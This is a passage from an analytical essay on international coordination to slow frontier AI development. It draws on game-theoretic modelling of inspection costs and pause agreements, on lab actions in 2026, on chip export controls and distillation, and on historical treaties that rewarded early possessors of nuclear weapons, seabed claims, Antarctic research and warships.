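Gan's game treats monitoring as something that states pay for. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think its main drawback is the risk to the inspected state's security. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see may also help its enemies attack it. If no level of access is both revealing enough and safe enough, rivals keep arming even though a deal would save both money. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991. In an appendix, they show that their main results hold when both sides may arm.

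In Iraq, UN inspectors looking for banned weapons also learned about the forces that protected Saddam Hussein, and American intelligence officers used the inspections to spy on those forces. Saddam therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even at sites where he had no banned weapons.

Weisiger notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that inspection and security are harder to combine when nuclear forces are small. An enemy that learns where a few missiles are might be able to destroy them all. Frontier AI also depends on relatively few sites, but satellites can already find the largest data centres. A government would most want to hide the model weights, training methods and military work inside them. An inspector who took a training method home would help the rival catch up, leaving the inspected state less time to respond to cheating.

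*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. Inspectors need more access when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, and that access reveals more when the technology is used throughout a country's armed forces and economy. Both conditions apply to AI. A tank factory is easier to inspect because tanks are easy to tell apart from civilian products, and counting them reveals little about the rest of the economy.

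This is a better reason for pessimism than the claim that rivals never cooperate. It would help to have ways of checking compliance that reveal almost nothing else, such as the tamper-proof devices that engineers hope to attach to AI chips. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can also make arms control between adversaries possible.

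### How long the leader would have to respond

Gan adds time to the game by asking how quickly a secret project could catch up. In this model, the state that is behind advances through its own research and through diffusion, the knowledge it picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it helps less as the gap narrows, and the follower has to close the last part mostly through its own, slower research.

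Gan takes two starting assumptions from the AI Futures Project: the follower is six months behind, and it would need 12 months to catch a leader that halted. The following formula shows how both can be true when the follower's own research runs at a constant speed:

catch-up time = lead × (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

Here *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader halts. When *u* is about 3.9, the catch-up time is twice the lead, and diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress. Gan's full model, in which research speeds up as AI improves, gives a share of 81%. Nobody has measured this share; Gan calculated it from the assumed lead and catch-up time. Assuming a four-month lead instead would give 94%.

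On these assumptions, the leader could pause alone for a year before the follower overtook it. In Gan's scenario, an unrestrained race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A year's pause by the leader alone, spent on safety research, reduces this to 29%, and a year's pause by both states reduces it to 27%. The advantage of an agreement is that it allows a longer pause, and a three-year pause reduces the chance to 2.3%. These figures depend on the assumption that the first state to finish developing the most advanced AI also ends the danger from the other's programme. Without that assumption, a two-year pause by both states still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

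A longer pause can also shrink the response window. Gan assumes that both states double their compute every six months during the pause, while their models do not improve. A secret project that starts later therefore begins with more chips and catches up sooner, even though the visible gap between the two states has not changed.

| Month in which cheating begins | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring, per state | What a pause is worth after that cost |
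|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 points | 1.64 points |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both states would rather race than accept the burden of enough inspection. They begin to prefer racing when the window falls to 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

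That number comes from two limits. First, inspectors must be likely enough to find a secret project that states are deterred from cheating. If inspectors discover secret projects at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance that they find one within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches the necessary 32% when *m* × *w* is 0.383. Second, monitoring must not take more from each state than it gains by pausing. Each gains 1.5 points from a joint pause compared with a race, and Gan subtracts 27*m* points for monitoring, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. At that rate, inspectors need at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

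The window shrinks to this length in month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold until month 31.8. By then, a state that cheated could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule, so cheap monitoring might support almost the whole pause. If monitoring cost twice as much, the states would never sign. If the leader needed two months to restart, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. A verified promise by both sides to do the same safety research would extend the agreement to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to each of them.

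A limit on chip production would stop the window from shrinking, unless researchers found ways to do more with the same chips.

### When the rivals are equal

An agreement is harder to sustain when neither state is ahead, because any secret progress immediately puts the cheat in front and the response window in its original sense disappears. A deal is possible in this case only if a small lead gives little advantage. Gan calculates that the deal would last until month 12.4 if a cheat needed a year's worth of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage. If six months' worth were enough, the deal could not start.

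Equal compute would make an agreement harder to reach even if one state's models were still behind. A follower six months behind, but with as much compute as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months. The states would then sign only if monitoring were much cheaper, though halving its cost would be enough. If China is closing the gap in compute, an agreement that could work now might not be possible in a few years.

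These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring as illustrations and writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. When Gan replaces the mild risks in the game with those of the model's own scenario, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a rival cheat than restart the race, and the rival would know this.

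Deterrence in the model is also weaker than it sounds. At the 32% threshold, a secret project still succeeds about two times in three, and the agreement survives only because the one-in-three chance of failure makes such a project unattractive on average. A cautious government might insist that a secret project have no more than a 10% chance of success. By Gan's formula, this would take about six times as much monitoring, and each state would lose more than 5 points to protect a gain of 1.5.

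The model may be too pessimistic in another respect, because it treats a state as having lost once its rival passes the frozen frontier. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader but then falls behind again, because it can no longer learn from a state ahead of it and its own research is slow. The leader still reaches the most advanced AI first. Cheating helps the follower in this case only if a temporary lead is useful, for example for a cyberattack. The finding that depends least on the chosen numbers is that a lead in capability gives a state less time the longer compute keeps growing.

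### What AI companies did in 2026

Companies face a similar dilemma, and in 2026 many of their leaders said they wanted a way out. *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees published on 28 July, had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signatories now include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Such knowledge has some value when each side races because it expects the others to.

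When Amodei called for slower progress in an essay on 12 September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed the idea within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month. Eleven weeks after the essay, VandeHei and Allen (2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*) found no new laws and no real enforcement.

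In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing with each other not to (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He objected to suspending antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel", and to replacing product liability with an approval process. After Amodei proposed legislation in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture". He argued that big labs could absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

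Although small companies have reason to worry about the cost of audits and licences, Sacks's advice is a weak answer to the race. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers to the others, and an agreement among competitors to hold back their products risks breaking antitrust law. Sacks tells companies to cooperate while opposing two of the usual ways to make cooperation last. Liability would help, but a company can pay damages only up to what it is worth, which would not cover a catastrophe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly calls liability vital but insufficient because the incentives do not align.

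Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

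Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees. By the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and much of the improvement in the next AI model comes from that research. A company can therefore delay its biggest training run for weeks, even in a race, and fall only slightly behind.

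Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. In a reply to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would spend the time refining the results, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. Rival governments would have the same doubts about each other, with less reason to expect a whistleblower.

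Anthropic's other experiment may matter more. The company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland's group estimates that doing this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

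In Gan's scenario, however, a rule that makes researchers use older models raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 87% if only the leading state adopts it. The rule slows the leader most in the late stages, when AI is most dangerous, and so lets the follower catch up. A rule that limits capability research to 5% of the leader's compute and gives 25% to safety lowers the chance to 41%. Lifland also prefers limits on research compute to Amodei's plan to block models that become too capable without better safeguards.

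Critics of Amodei, such as Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, think any such rule would help Beijing. Amodei replies, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That may be true of precautions that last months. But Lifland wants a slowdown of many years, which would far outlast the American lead, so a purely domestic one cannot be enough for him.

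### The discoveries that labs withheld

Rival labs have found it easier to limit what they publish. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms. The companies told the US government first, withheld their methods, restricted access to the findings and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They said the public faced no immediate threat.

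The National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies announced no pause in their joint statement, so they kept dangerous knowledge from spreading without agreeing to stop producing it.

The two companies had little reason to abandon their restraint. A lab that published a recipe for attacking the internet would anger its customers and its government and gain hardly any advantage over its competitor, whereas a lab that secretly trained a better model could gain a great deal. The restraint can also end once users move to newer encryption standards that the weaknesses do not affect. Both companies brought the date of their own switch forward to the first half of 2027.

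Secrecy may not last even that long. If two labs could make such discoveries separately, a third may too. Cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) uses this point to argue against slowing the research. She writes that nobody can assume the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. She supports careful disclosure, which can at least give defenders a head start.

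### Slowing China without its consent

A government that cannot persuade its rival to slow down can try to force it. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Such controls do not require China to trust the United States or sign an agreement, but they also give China no reason to comply.

The controls have caused Chinese developers trouble. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. But DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia had weakened so that it could legally sell them in China. Washington banned those too in 2023. Smugglers brought in other chips. Washington has also wavered, and in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the rules had allowed.

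After four years of controls, China is still behind, though not by much. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He supports the controls and competes with Chinese developers, so he has no obvious motive to understate the lead. But the size of the lag does not show what the controls achieved, because without them China might have caught up or might be just as far behind.

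Developers who are short of chips can turn to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the expensive training, so the imitator needs only access to its answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

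It is uncertain how much China has gained from using US models to train its own. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, Reuters (2026) quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers this the main reason the gap between US and Chinese AI has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. American officials and Chinese developers each have an interest in having their own version believed.

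If the US official is right, better protection of American models might slow China more than tighter chip controls would. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for limits on hardware, adds 1.3 months to the time the follower needs to catch a halted leader, while halving diffusion adds 2.9 months. Gan does not compare how hard the two would be to achieve, and diffusion includes published research and stolen secrets as well as distillation. Delaying a release also denies distillers a new model to copy, so a lab may lose less ground to Chinese rivals by holding back a finished model than by holding back training.

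Distillation would matter less during a halt. It lets a follower stay close behind a leader that keeps improving, but it does little to help the follower pass a leader that has stopped. A secret Chinese project trying to pass a frozen American frontier would have to rely on its own research and its own chips, so export controls would matter most in this case.

Amodei wants Washington to keep the controls while it seeks coordination with China on AI safety. He also asks Congress for three bills, which Mowshowitz lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The two governments have so far set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it does not commit either of them to slow down. A wider lead gives the United States more time to respond to cheating, which is a reason to combine pressure with talks, but it may also make China less willing to keep a bargain. When Gan assumes that the leader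 would hold 55% of control over advanced AI instead of 50%, the follower has less to gain from cooperating and more reason to cheat, and the modeled agreement lasts until month 10.8 instead of month 18.9.

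## Which treaties rewarded states that moved first, and did others hurry to qualify?

An international agreement on AI, whether it halted development or only limited some uses, would have to settle how to treat states that already had the technology. Negotiators of earlier treaties solved this problem several times with a grandfather clause or something close to one. Depending on the treaty, states qualified by the date of a nuclear explosion, money spent on exploration, research on the ground or the size of an existing fleet. These treaties are the most direct evidence for the advice to adopt early, because their texts reward states that moved first.

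### A nuclear explosion before 1967

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides its members into two classes. The text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five states that qualified were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promise not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but may meanwhile keep their own. All other members may not have nuclear weapons and must let inspectors check their peaceful nuclear work.

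Each of the five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty can also veto amendments, which lets them protect their position. States on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency have the same veto, but only while they hold a seat.

China is the best evidence that being early mattered in itself. It was poor when it first tested a bomb in 1964, and the government in Taiwan held its seat at the United Nations. China took no part in the talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and France boycotted them. Neither joined the treaty until 1992, yet it recognizes both as nuclear-weapon states. West Germany and Japan, though far richer than China, never got that status.

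No state is known to have hurried to qualify. VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019* (2019), from a disarmament centre in Vienna, lists countries that observers in the 1960s thought technically able to follow France and China in acquiring nuclear weapons within ten years, including Australia, Canada, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and India. None of them tested a weapon before the treaty's cutoff date of 1 January 1967. The United States and the Soviet Union did not propose that date until 24 August 1967, so no state could have rushed to test before it once it was public. The State Department's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967) justified the date by citing a UN resolution of late 1966, which had asked all states to do nothing that would spread nuclear weapons during the talks. Setting a cutoff date in the past is a simple way to prevent a rush, and the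 drafters of an AI agreement could do the same.

A state gained nothing under this clause for being almost able to build a bomb. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, a collection of declassified American documents, describes Australian atomic officials who were confident they could make a weapon "on short notice", and a prime minister who did not want to give up the option for 25 years. Australia eventually joined the treaty as a non-nuclear state, with no special status.

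States without the bomb did, however, influence the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as the Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev describes in a history translated for the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2017). The draft of August 1967 had no article on disarmament. Mexico proposed one, and in January 1968 the two superpowers adopted a version without Mexico's list of specific measures. Sweden then persuaded them to mention nuclear disarmament explicitly and promise talks at an early date. Mexico and others also strengthened the article on sharing peaceful nuclear technology, and Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, complained that the "ransom" for their signatures was getting out of control. According to the National Security Archive, President Johnson joked that the Germans had practically written the treaty.

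These states had influence because a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons would achieve little unless the countries that might build them joined. But they failed to get a deadline for disarmament, the demand the nuclear powers most wanted to refuse, and the treaty still has none. The Soviet Union rejected Romania's request for concrete steps towards disarmament within five years.

### India's missed deadline

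India lost more than any other country by missing the treaty's cut-off for recognition as a nuclear power. IDSA's *NPT@50*, a study by an Indian defence think tank, uses government papers from April 1968 to show that officials had already decided not to sign. In public, India objected that the treaty was unequal and did nothing to reduce existing arsenals, but the papers show that its more practical concern was to keep open the option of building a bomb. China could go on enlarging its arsenal as a recognised nuclear power, whereas India could join only by giving up the means to match it. One senior official advised the delegation not to dwell on the Chinese threat, because he worried that the nuclear powers would respond by offering security guarantees and that Indians would demand a bomb even more loudly.

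India exploded its first device in May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. A test with that label would still have qualified if India had held it before 1967, since the treaty counts any "nuclear explosive device". In a chapter on India's refusal to sign, Kumar asks why the country did not test in time. Homi Bhabha, who led India's atomic programme, said in October 1964 that India could explode a device within 18 months of deciding to. If he was right, India could have qualified, but historians doubt his estimate, and nobody in Delhi knew that a deadline was coming.

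Staying outside the treaty hurt India. Weiss (2010), in *India and the NPT*, writes that other countries cut off nuclear trade with India for decades, which significantly slowed its nuclear power programme and harmed other high-technology industries. In 2008 the United States and the other main suppliers agreed to resume the trade. India recovered part of what it had lost by moving late because it had become a large market and a possible counterweight to China. It still could not join the treaty without giving up its nuclear weapons.

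### Thirty million dollars on the seabed

In the 1970s, mining companies expected to soon be collecting lumps of ore containing manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper from the deep ocean floor. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, treats the seabed beyond national limits as the common heritage of mankind. It provided for an International Seabed Authority to license mining there, and for a mining company called the Enterprise to work on the Authority's behalf. Some states and companies had already spent heavily on exploration and wanted protection. A resolution in the UN conference's final documents set terms on which they could become "pioneer investors".

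| Part of the bargain | Terms |
|---|---|
| Money | At least $30 million in 1982 dollars, of which at least a tenth had to go on finding and surveying the site |
| Deadline for spending it | 1 January 1983, or 1 January 1985 for developing states |
| Signature | The sponsoring state had to sign the convention |
| Rights gained | Exclusive exploration of up to 150,000 square kilometres; approval of a later mining plan that followed the rules; priority for production permits over everyone except the Enterprise |
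| Price | A $250,000 fee and $1 million a year; a second site of equal estimated value for the Enterprise or developing states, with the survey data; training and technology for the Enterprise; the return of at least half the pioneer's own site in stages |

The conference adopted these terms in April 1982, before either spending deadline, so a state could in theory have hurried to meet them. But the negotiators had written the resolution largely to cover investors they already knew, and it named France, India, Japan and the Soviet Union, along with four groups of companies from Western countries and Japan.

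The states that hurried did so to protect claims. *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining*, an official history by Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne (2002), describes how six industrialised states passed their own seabed mining laws between 1980 and 1985 and agreed to recognise one another's sites. Developing countries and the Soviet Union called these laws invalid. In 1981 the United States objected to the draft convention partly because it did not protect early investments. The pioneer terms met that objection, but the United States still voted against the convention because of its other objections. Most of the Soviet bloc abstained because the resolution recognised more sites for Western countries.

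India, which had been too late for nuclear status, was the first country to benefit. The commission preparing the new Authority registered it as a pioneer on 17 August 1987 and gave it exclusive rights to explore 150,000 square kilometres of the Indian Ocean. According to *Sea Law Commission registers India as first pioneer investor* (1987), overlapping claims by France, Japan and the Soviet Union in the northern Pacific had delayed all the registrations by three years. India had an advantage because its rivals were not competing for sites in the Indian Ocean.

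The list of pioneers stayed open much longer than the list of nuclear powers. China and a group of mostly Eastern European states joined it in 1991, and South Korea in August 1994. By then the privilege looked much less valuable. The United Nations' *Report on the Status of the Implementation of the Obligations* (1994) records experts' conclusion that commercial deep seabed mining would not begin before 2000, and probably not before 2010. The commission waived the pioneers' annual fee and postponed some of their exploration duties.

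Pioneer status gave states a voice when governments rewrote the mining rules in the early 1990s. The collected papers of those talks (International Seabed Authority, 2022) contain amendments that six registered pioneers, including India, jointly proposed to an August 1993 draft. But the United States, which was not a pioneer, had the most influence over the new rules. It had never signed the convention, and other governments changed the rules partly to bring it in. Nandan and colleagues write that the problems on the agenda were broadly those the Reagan administration had raised in 1981. The 1994 agreement dropped compulsory technology transfer and the subsidies for the Enterprise.

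The United States has still not joined the International Seabed Authority. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026) reports that in July 2026 members elected Italy to the Authority's Council on the understanding that Italy would give up its seat if the United States joined. The Council also reserves seats for the countries that have invested most in seabed mining, so early investment still has some political value.

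The exclusive right has had no commercial value so far. In July 2026, nearly 39 years after India's registration, the Authority still had no approved regulations for commercial mining, and 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause. Many licence holders were spending much less on exploration than they had planned, and blamed the missing rules. A mining company had also applied to the US government for permission to mine under American law. Washington had approved no such application by the end of July, but the case shows that an exclusive right created by a treaty does not bind states that never accepted the treaty.

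### Research stations in Antarctica

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. All had taken part in research on the continent during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide scientific programme, and they gave themselves permanent seats at the meetings that make the rules for Antarctica. A state that joins later can attend but has no say in decisions until it demonstrates its interest by "conducting substantial scientific research activity there", for example by setting up a station or sending an expedition. States that pass this test have consultative status and decide by consensus, so each has a veto.

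Only Poland and West Germany qualified for consultative status in the Antarctic Treaty's first twenty years. In 1982 the consultative states began negotiating rules for mining in Antarctica, and between 1983 and 1990 thirteen more countries qualified, including Brazil, China and India. India's first expedition reached Antarctica in January 1982. India joined the treaty in August 1983 and had consultative status within a month.

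This looks like a rush, and the prospect of minerals was probably one cause, along with prestige and scientific interest. The existing members also had a reason to welcome newcomers, because Malaysia was attacking the treaty at the United Nations as a rich countries' club, and that charge was easier to answer with India and Brazil among the members. The newcomers never got any minerals, and in 1991 the consultative states agreed to ban mining, but the newcomers still have a veto over the continent's rules.

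An activity test is fairer to latecomers than a cutoff date, because a country can still pass it decades later by doing the required activity. But under the Antarctic Treaty, the states that already have consultative status decide whether a country has passed. In 2024 they could not agree to grant that status to either Canada or Belarus.

### Battleships afloat in 1921

At the Washington conference of November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the naval powers stop building battleships and limit their future fleets in proportion to their existing strength, counting ships under construction. The treaty they signed in February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of roughly 5:5:3:1.7:1.7.

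The clearest attempt to qualify at the last minute involved the Japanese battleship *Mutsu*. Hughes listed it for scrapping because he considered it unfinished. Japan had commissioned it on 24 October, less than three weeks before the conference opened, and insisted that it was complete. The Americans and the British doubted this, but Japan kept the ship. In exchange, the United States finished two battleships that it had offered to scrap and Britain built two new ones, which offset much of Japan's gain.

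The shares started from existing fleets but also reflected each state's expected strength and what its rivals knew about its bargaining position. Britain had the largest navy but accepted equality with the United States because it could not afford to keep up with American shipyards. Japan wanted 70% of the American total and settled for 60%, partly in return for an American and British promise not to build new bases in much of the western Pacific. American code-breakers had also read the Japanese delegation's instructions and knew it would give way.

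### Why India shot down a satellite

On 27 March 2019 India launched a missile that destroyed one of its own satellites, Microsat-R, about 300 kilometres above the Earth. Only the United States, Russia and China had done this before. People who think that states race to qualify under future treaties often cite the test, because India had missed the cut-off for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

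Indian officials came close to making this argument. In a passage quoted in ThePrint's *Mission Shakti cements India's position at the 'Space NPT' high table*, the foreign ministry wrote that India, as a "major space faring nation with proven space technology", expected to "play a role in the future in the drafting of international law" on space weapons. On the timing, the ministry wrote only that India had tested after becoming confident of success, and that the test reflected the government's intention to improve national security. In these statements, it did not mention a wish to act before a ban.

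Analysts have attributed that motive to India. The contributor to ThePrint inferred from the timing that Delhi did not want to repeat its experience with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Secure World Foundation's *Indian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) goes further and describes securing a place under a future ban as likely "a prime motivation". The foundation, an American group that studies space security, reasons that India may have needed to prove the capability before its politicians could support a ban, and that the weapon is more useful for bargaining than for fighting. This is plausible, but the foundation cites no Indian document or official to support it.

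Tellis (2019), in *India's ASAT Test*, thinks India tested an anti-satellite weapon mainly to show China that it could retaliate. He also lists two further aims, which were to act before a ban and to use a period when a friendly American administration was unlikely to object much. China had destroyed a satellite in 2007, and Indian officials realised that their own satellites were exposed. In 2012 the head of India's defence research organisation said the country had the necessary components, but the government of the day did not want a test. Narendra Modi's government apparently decided on one about two years before it took place.

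Some observers suspected an election stunt because Modi announced the success on television two weeks before a general election began. Tellis doubts this because the decision was made early and a first attempt had failed on 12 February. Those facts make the election an unlikely reason for the programme. They are weaker evidence that it didn't influence the date, since both attempts came in the months before the vote and a success in either would have suited Modi.

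Deterrence also has a weakness as an explanation. Tellis himself argues that the weapon would do little against the jamming, lasers and cyberattacks that China is more likely to use. But a government may still want a weapon of limited use if its rival has one. Overall, rivalry with China best explains why India wanted the capability. The fear of a ban probably added to the case for demonstrating it in public, though the published evidence supports only a small contribution.

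There is also little evidence that India gained anything in negotiations. The Space Review's *India's space security policy, part 1* notes that a UN expert group on space had left India out in 2013, which taught Indian officials how much status as a space power mattered. But by March 2019 India already had a member in the next such group, which was meeting in Geneva the week of the test. States have not agreed a binding ban since then, so India has had no grandfather clause to benefit from. In December 2022, 155 states voted for a UN resolution against destructive tests of this kind, which calls for the same restraint from all states, whether or not they have tested.

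India abstained, partly because the resolution was not binding. It had called for a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1986, when it had none, and The Space Review warns that it will waste its new bargaining power if it does not take the lead. The debris from its test also harmed everyone who uses space. Indian officials said the debris would fall within 45 days, but according to the Secure World Foundation it took more than three years.

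### Nuclear tests before a test ban

An expected rule can cause a rush even if it gives nobody special status, because people want to finish what they are doing before it stops them. On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. The United States then carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the seven weeks before the deadline, although some were very small. The Soviet Union ran its own autumn series and fired the last two shots in early November. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain together conducted 116 tests in 1958, about twice as many as the year before, and none in 1959.

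A similar but smaller rush came before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. France ended a three-year pause in testing and exploded six nuclear devices between September 1995 and January 1996, partly to collect data for computer simulations that would replace testing. China tested four times in 1995 and 1996 and announced its own moratorium on the day of the last test. Both countries signed the treaty that September. Its terms apply equally to every member, but states that had tested many times could keep their data, which made the ban easier for them to accept.

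India saw that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would favor states that had already tested nuclear weapons, and it refused to sign. It had prepared to test in late 1995 but held back after American satellites detected the work and the United States pressed it not to test. In 1996 India blocked the treaty in the negotiating conference. Other states then took the text to the UN General Assembly and adopted it there, but the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries, including India, ratify it. India tested in May 1998, Pakistan followed within weeks, and the treaty has still not entered into force.

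Advance notice made these rushes possible. Eisenhower gave the weapons laboratories ten weeks' notice, and the test-ban talks of the 1990s gave governments more than two years. The drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty prevented such a rush by choosing a cutoff date that had already passed.

### Buying AI chips before export controls

Chinese companies have also bought AI chips ahead of US export controls. High-Flyer, the Chinese investment fund that founded DeepSeek, reportedly bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in October 2022. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new controls. The United States tightened its rules two months later. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese companies, including Huawei,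 were stockpiling advanced memory chips from Samsung for the same reason.

These purchases resemble the nuclear tests of 1958 more than an attempt to win treaty status. The buyers wanted chips that they would soon be unable to get, and nobody had promised them any rights for owning a certain number by a certain date. No AI treaty contains such a promise, and there is no public evidence that a state has trained or deployed a model to qualify for one. American officials say that the leader in AI will set the standards, but they are expressing a hope for general influence and not referring to any treaty clause.

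A badly designed halt could still create this incentive. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would stop large new training runs but let people keep many existing models. A company that knew the starting date would want to finish its largest run before then. If negotiators instead allocated chips according to what each state already owned, as the 1922 Washington treaty did with warships, every government would have a reason to build data centres during the talks. Negotiators could reduce both incentives by counting only the models and chips that existed before the talks began, although a state that had been catching up quickly would probably object, much as India did.

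### Weapons that brought their owners no privilege

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 gives no advantage to states that acquired chemical weapons early. Members that own such weapons must declare them, destroy all of them, and pay for both the destruction and the inspectors who check it. They had ten years from 1997 to finish, and up to five more with permission. India, which had denied having chemical weapons, declared about 1,000 tonnes of them after the convention took effect and finished destroying them in 2009. The United States finished in 2023, after spending tens of billions of dollars. The convention favours countries with large civilian chemical industries when it allocates seats on its governing council, whether or not they had chemical weapons. The earlier convention on biological weapons also gives former possessors no special rights.

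The nuclear and naval treaties rewarded possession because the leading powers intended to keep their weapons and wanted to limit everyone else's, or to stop an expensive competition among themselves. By the 1990s the leading powers had decided they could do without chemical weapons, so they did not seek a right to keep them. An AI agreement could follow either pattern. A freeze on frontier models would probably preserve the leaders' advantage, at least at first, whereas under a ban on autonomous weapons, the armies that had bought the most would pay the most to scrap them.

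## Do the first users of a weapon shape the law on its use?

Most weapons treaties contain no grandfather clause, but an early adopter could still influence the law through its practice. That practice may become customary international law, which also binds states that never signed a treaty. A first user usually wants freedom to act, and international law generally lets states do what no rule forbids, so it often needs only to stop a prohibition from forming, which is easier than creating a new rule.

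### How practice becomes law

The leading judgment on customary law concerned the seabed of the North Sea. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted their seabed boundaries with West Germany to run at an equal distance from the nearest points of each country's coast. Germany's coast curves inward, so this method would have left it with a small share. A 1958 convention contained the method. Germany had not ratified the convention, but its neighbours argued that the method had become customary law and bound Germany anyway.

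In 1969 the International Court of Justice rejected this argument. It required practice that was "both extensive and virtually uniform", including the practice of states "whose interests are specially affected". States also had to believe that the law required them to act as they did (*opinio juris*). Denmark and the Netherlands had cited about fifteen boundaries, but more than half of the states concerned had joined the convention or soon would, so they were presumably just applying it. The judges found "not a shred of evidence" that the other states felt bound. The Court noted that regular practice does not prove such a belief, since states almost always observe diplomatic ceremony but do so out of courtesy or tradition.

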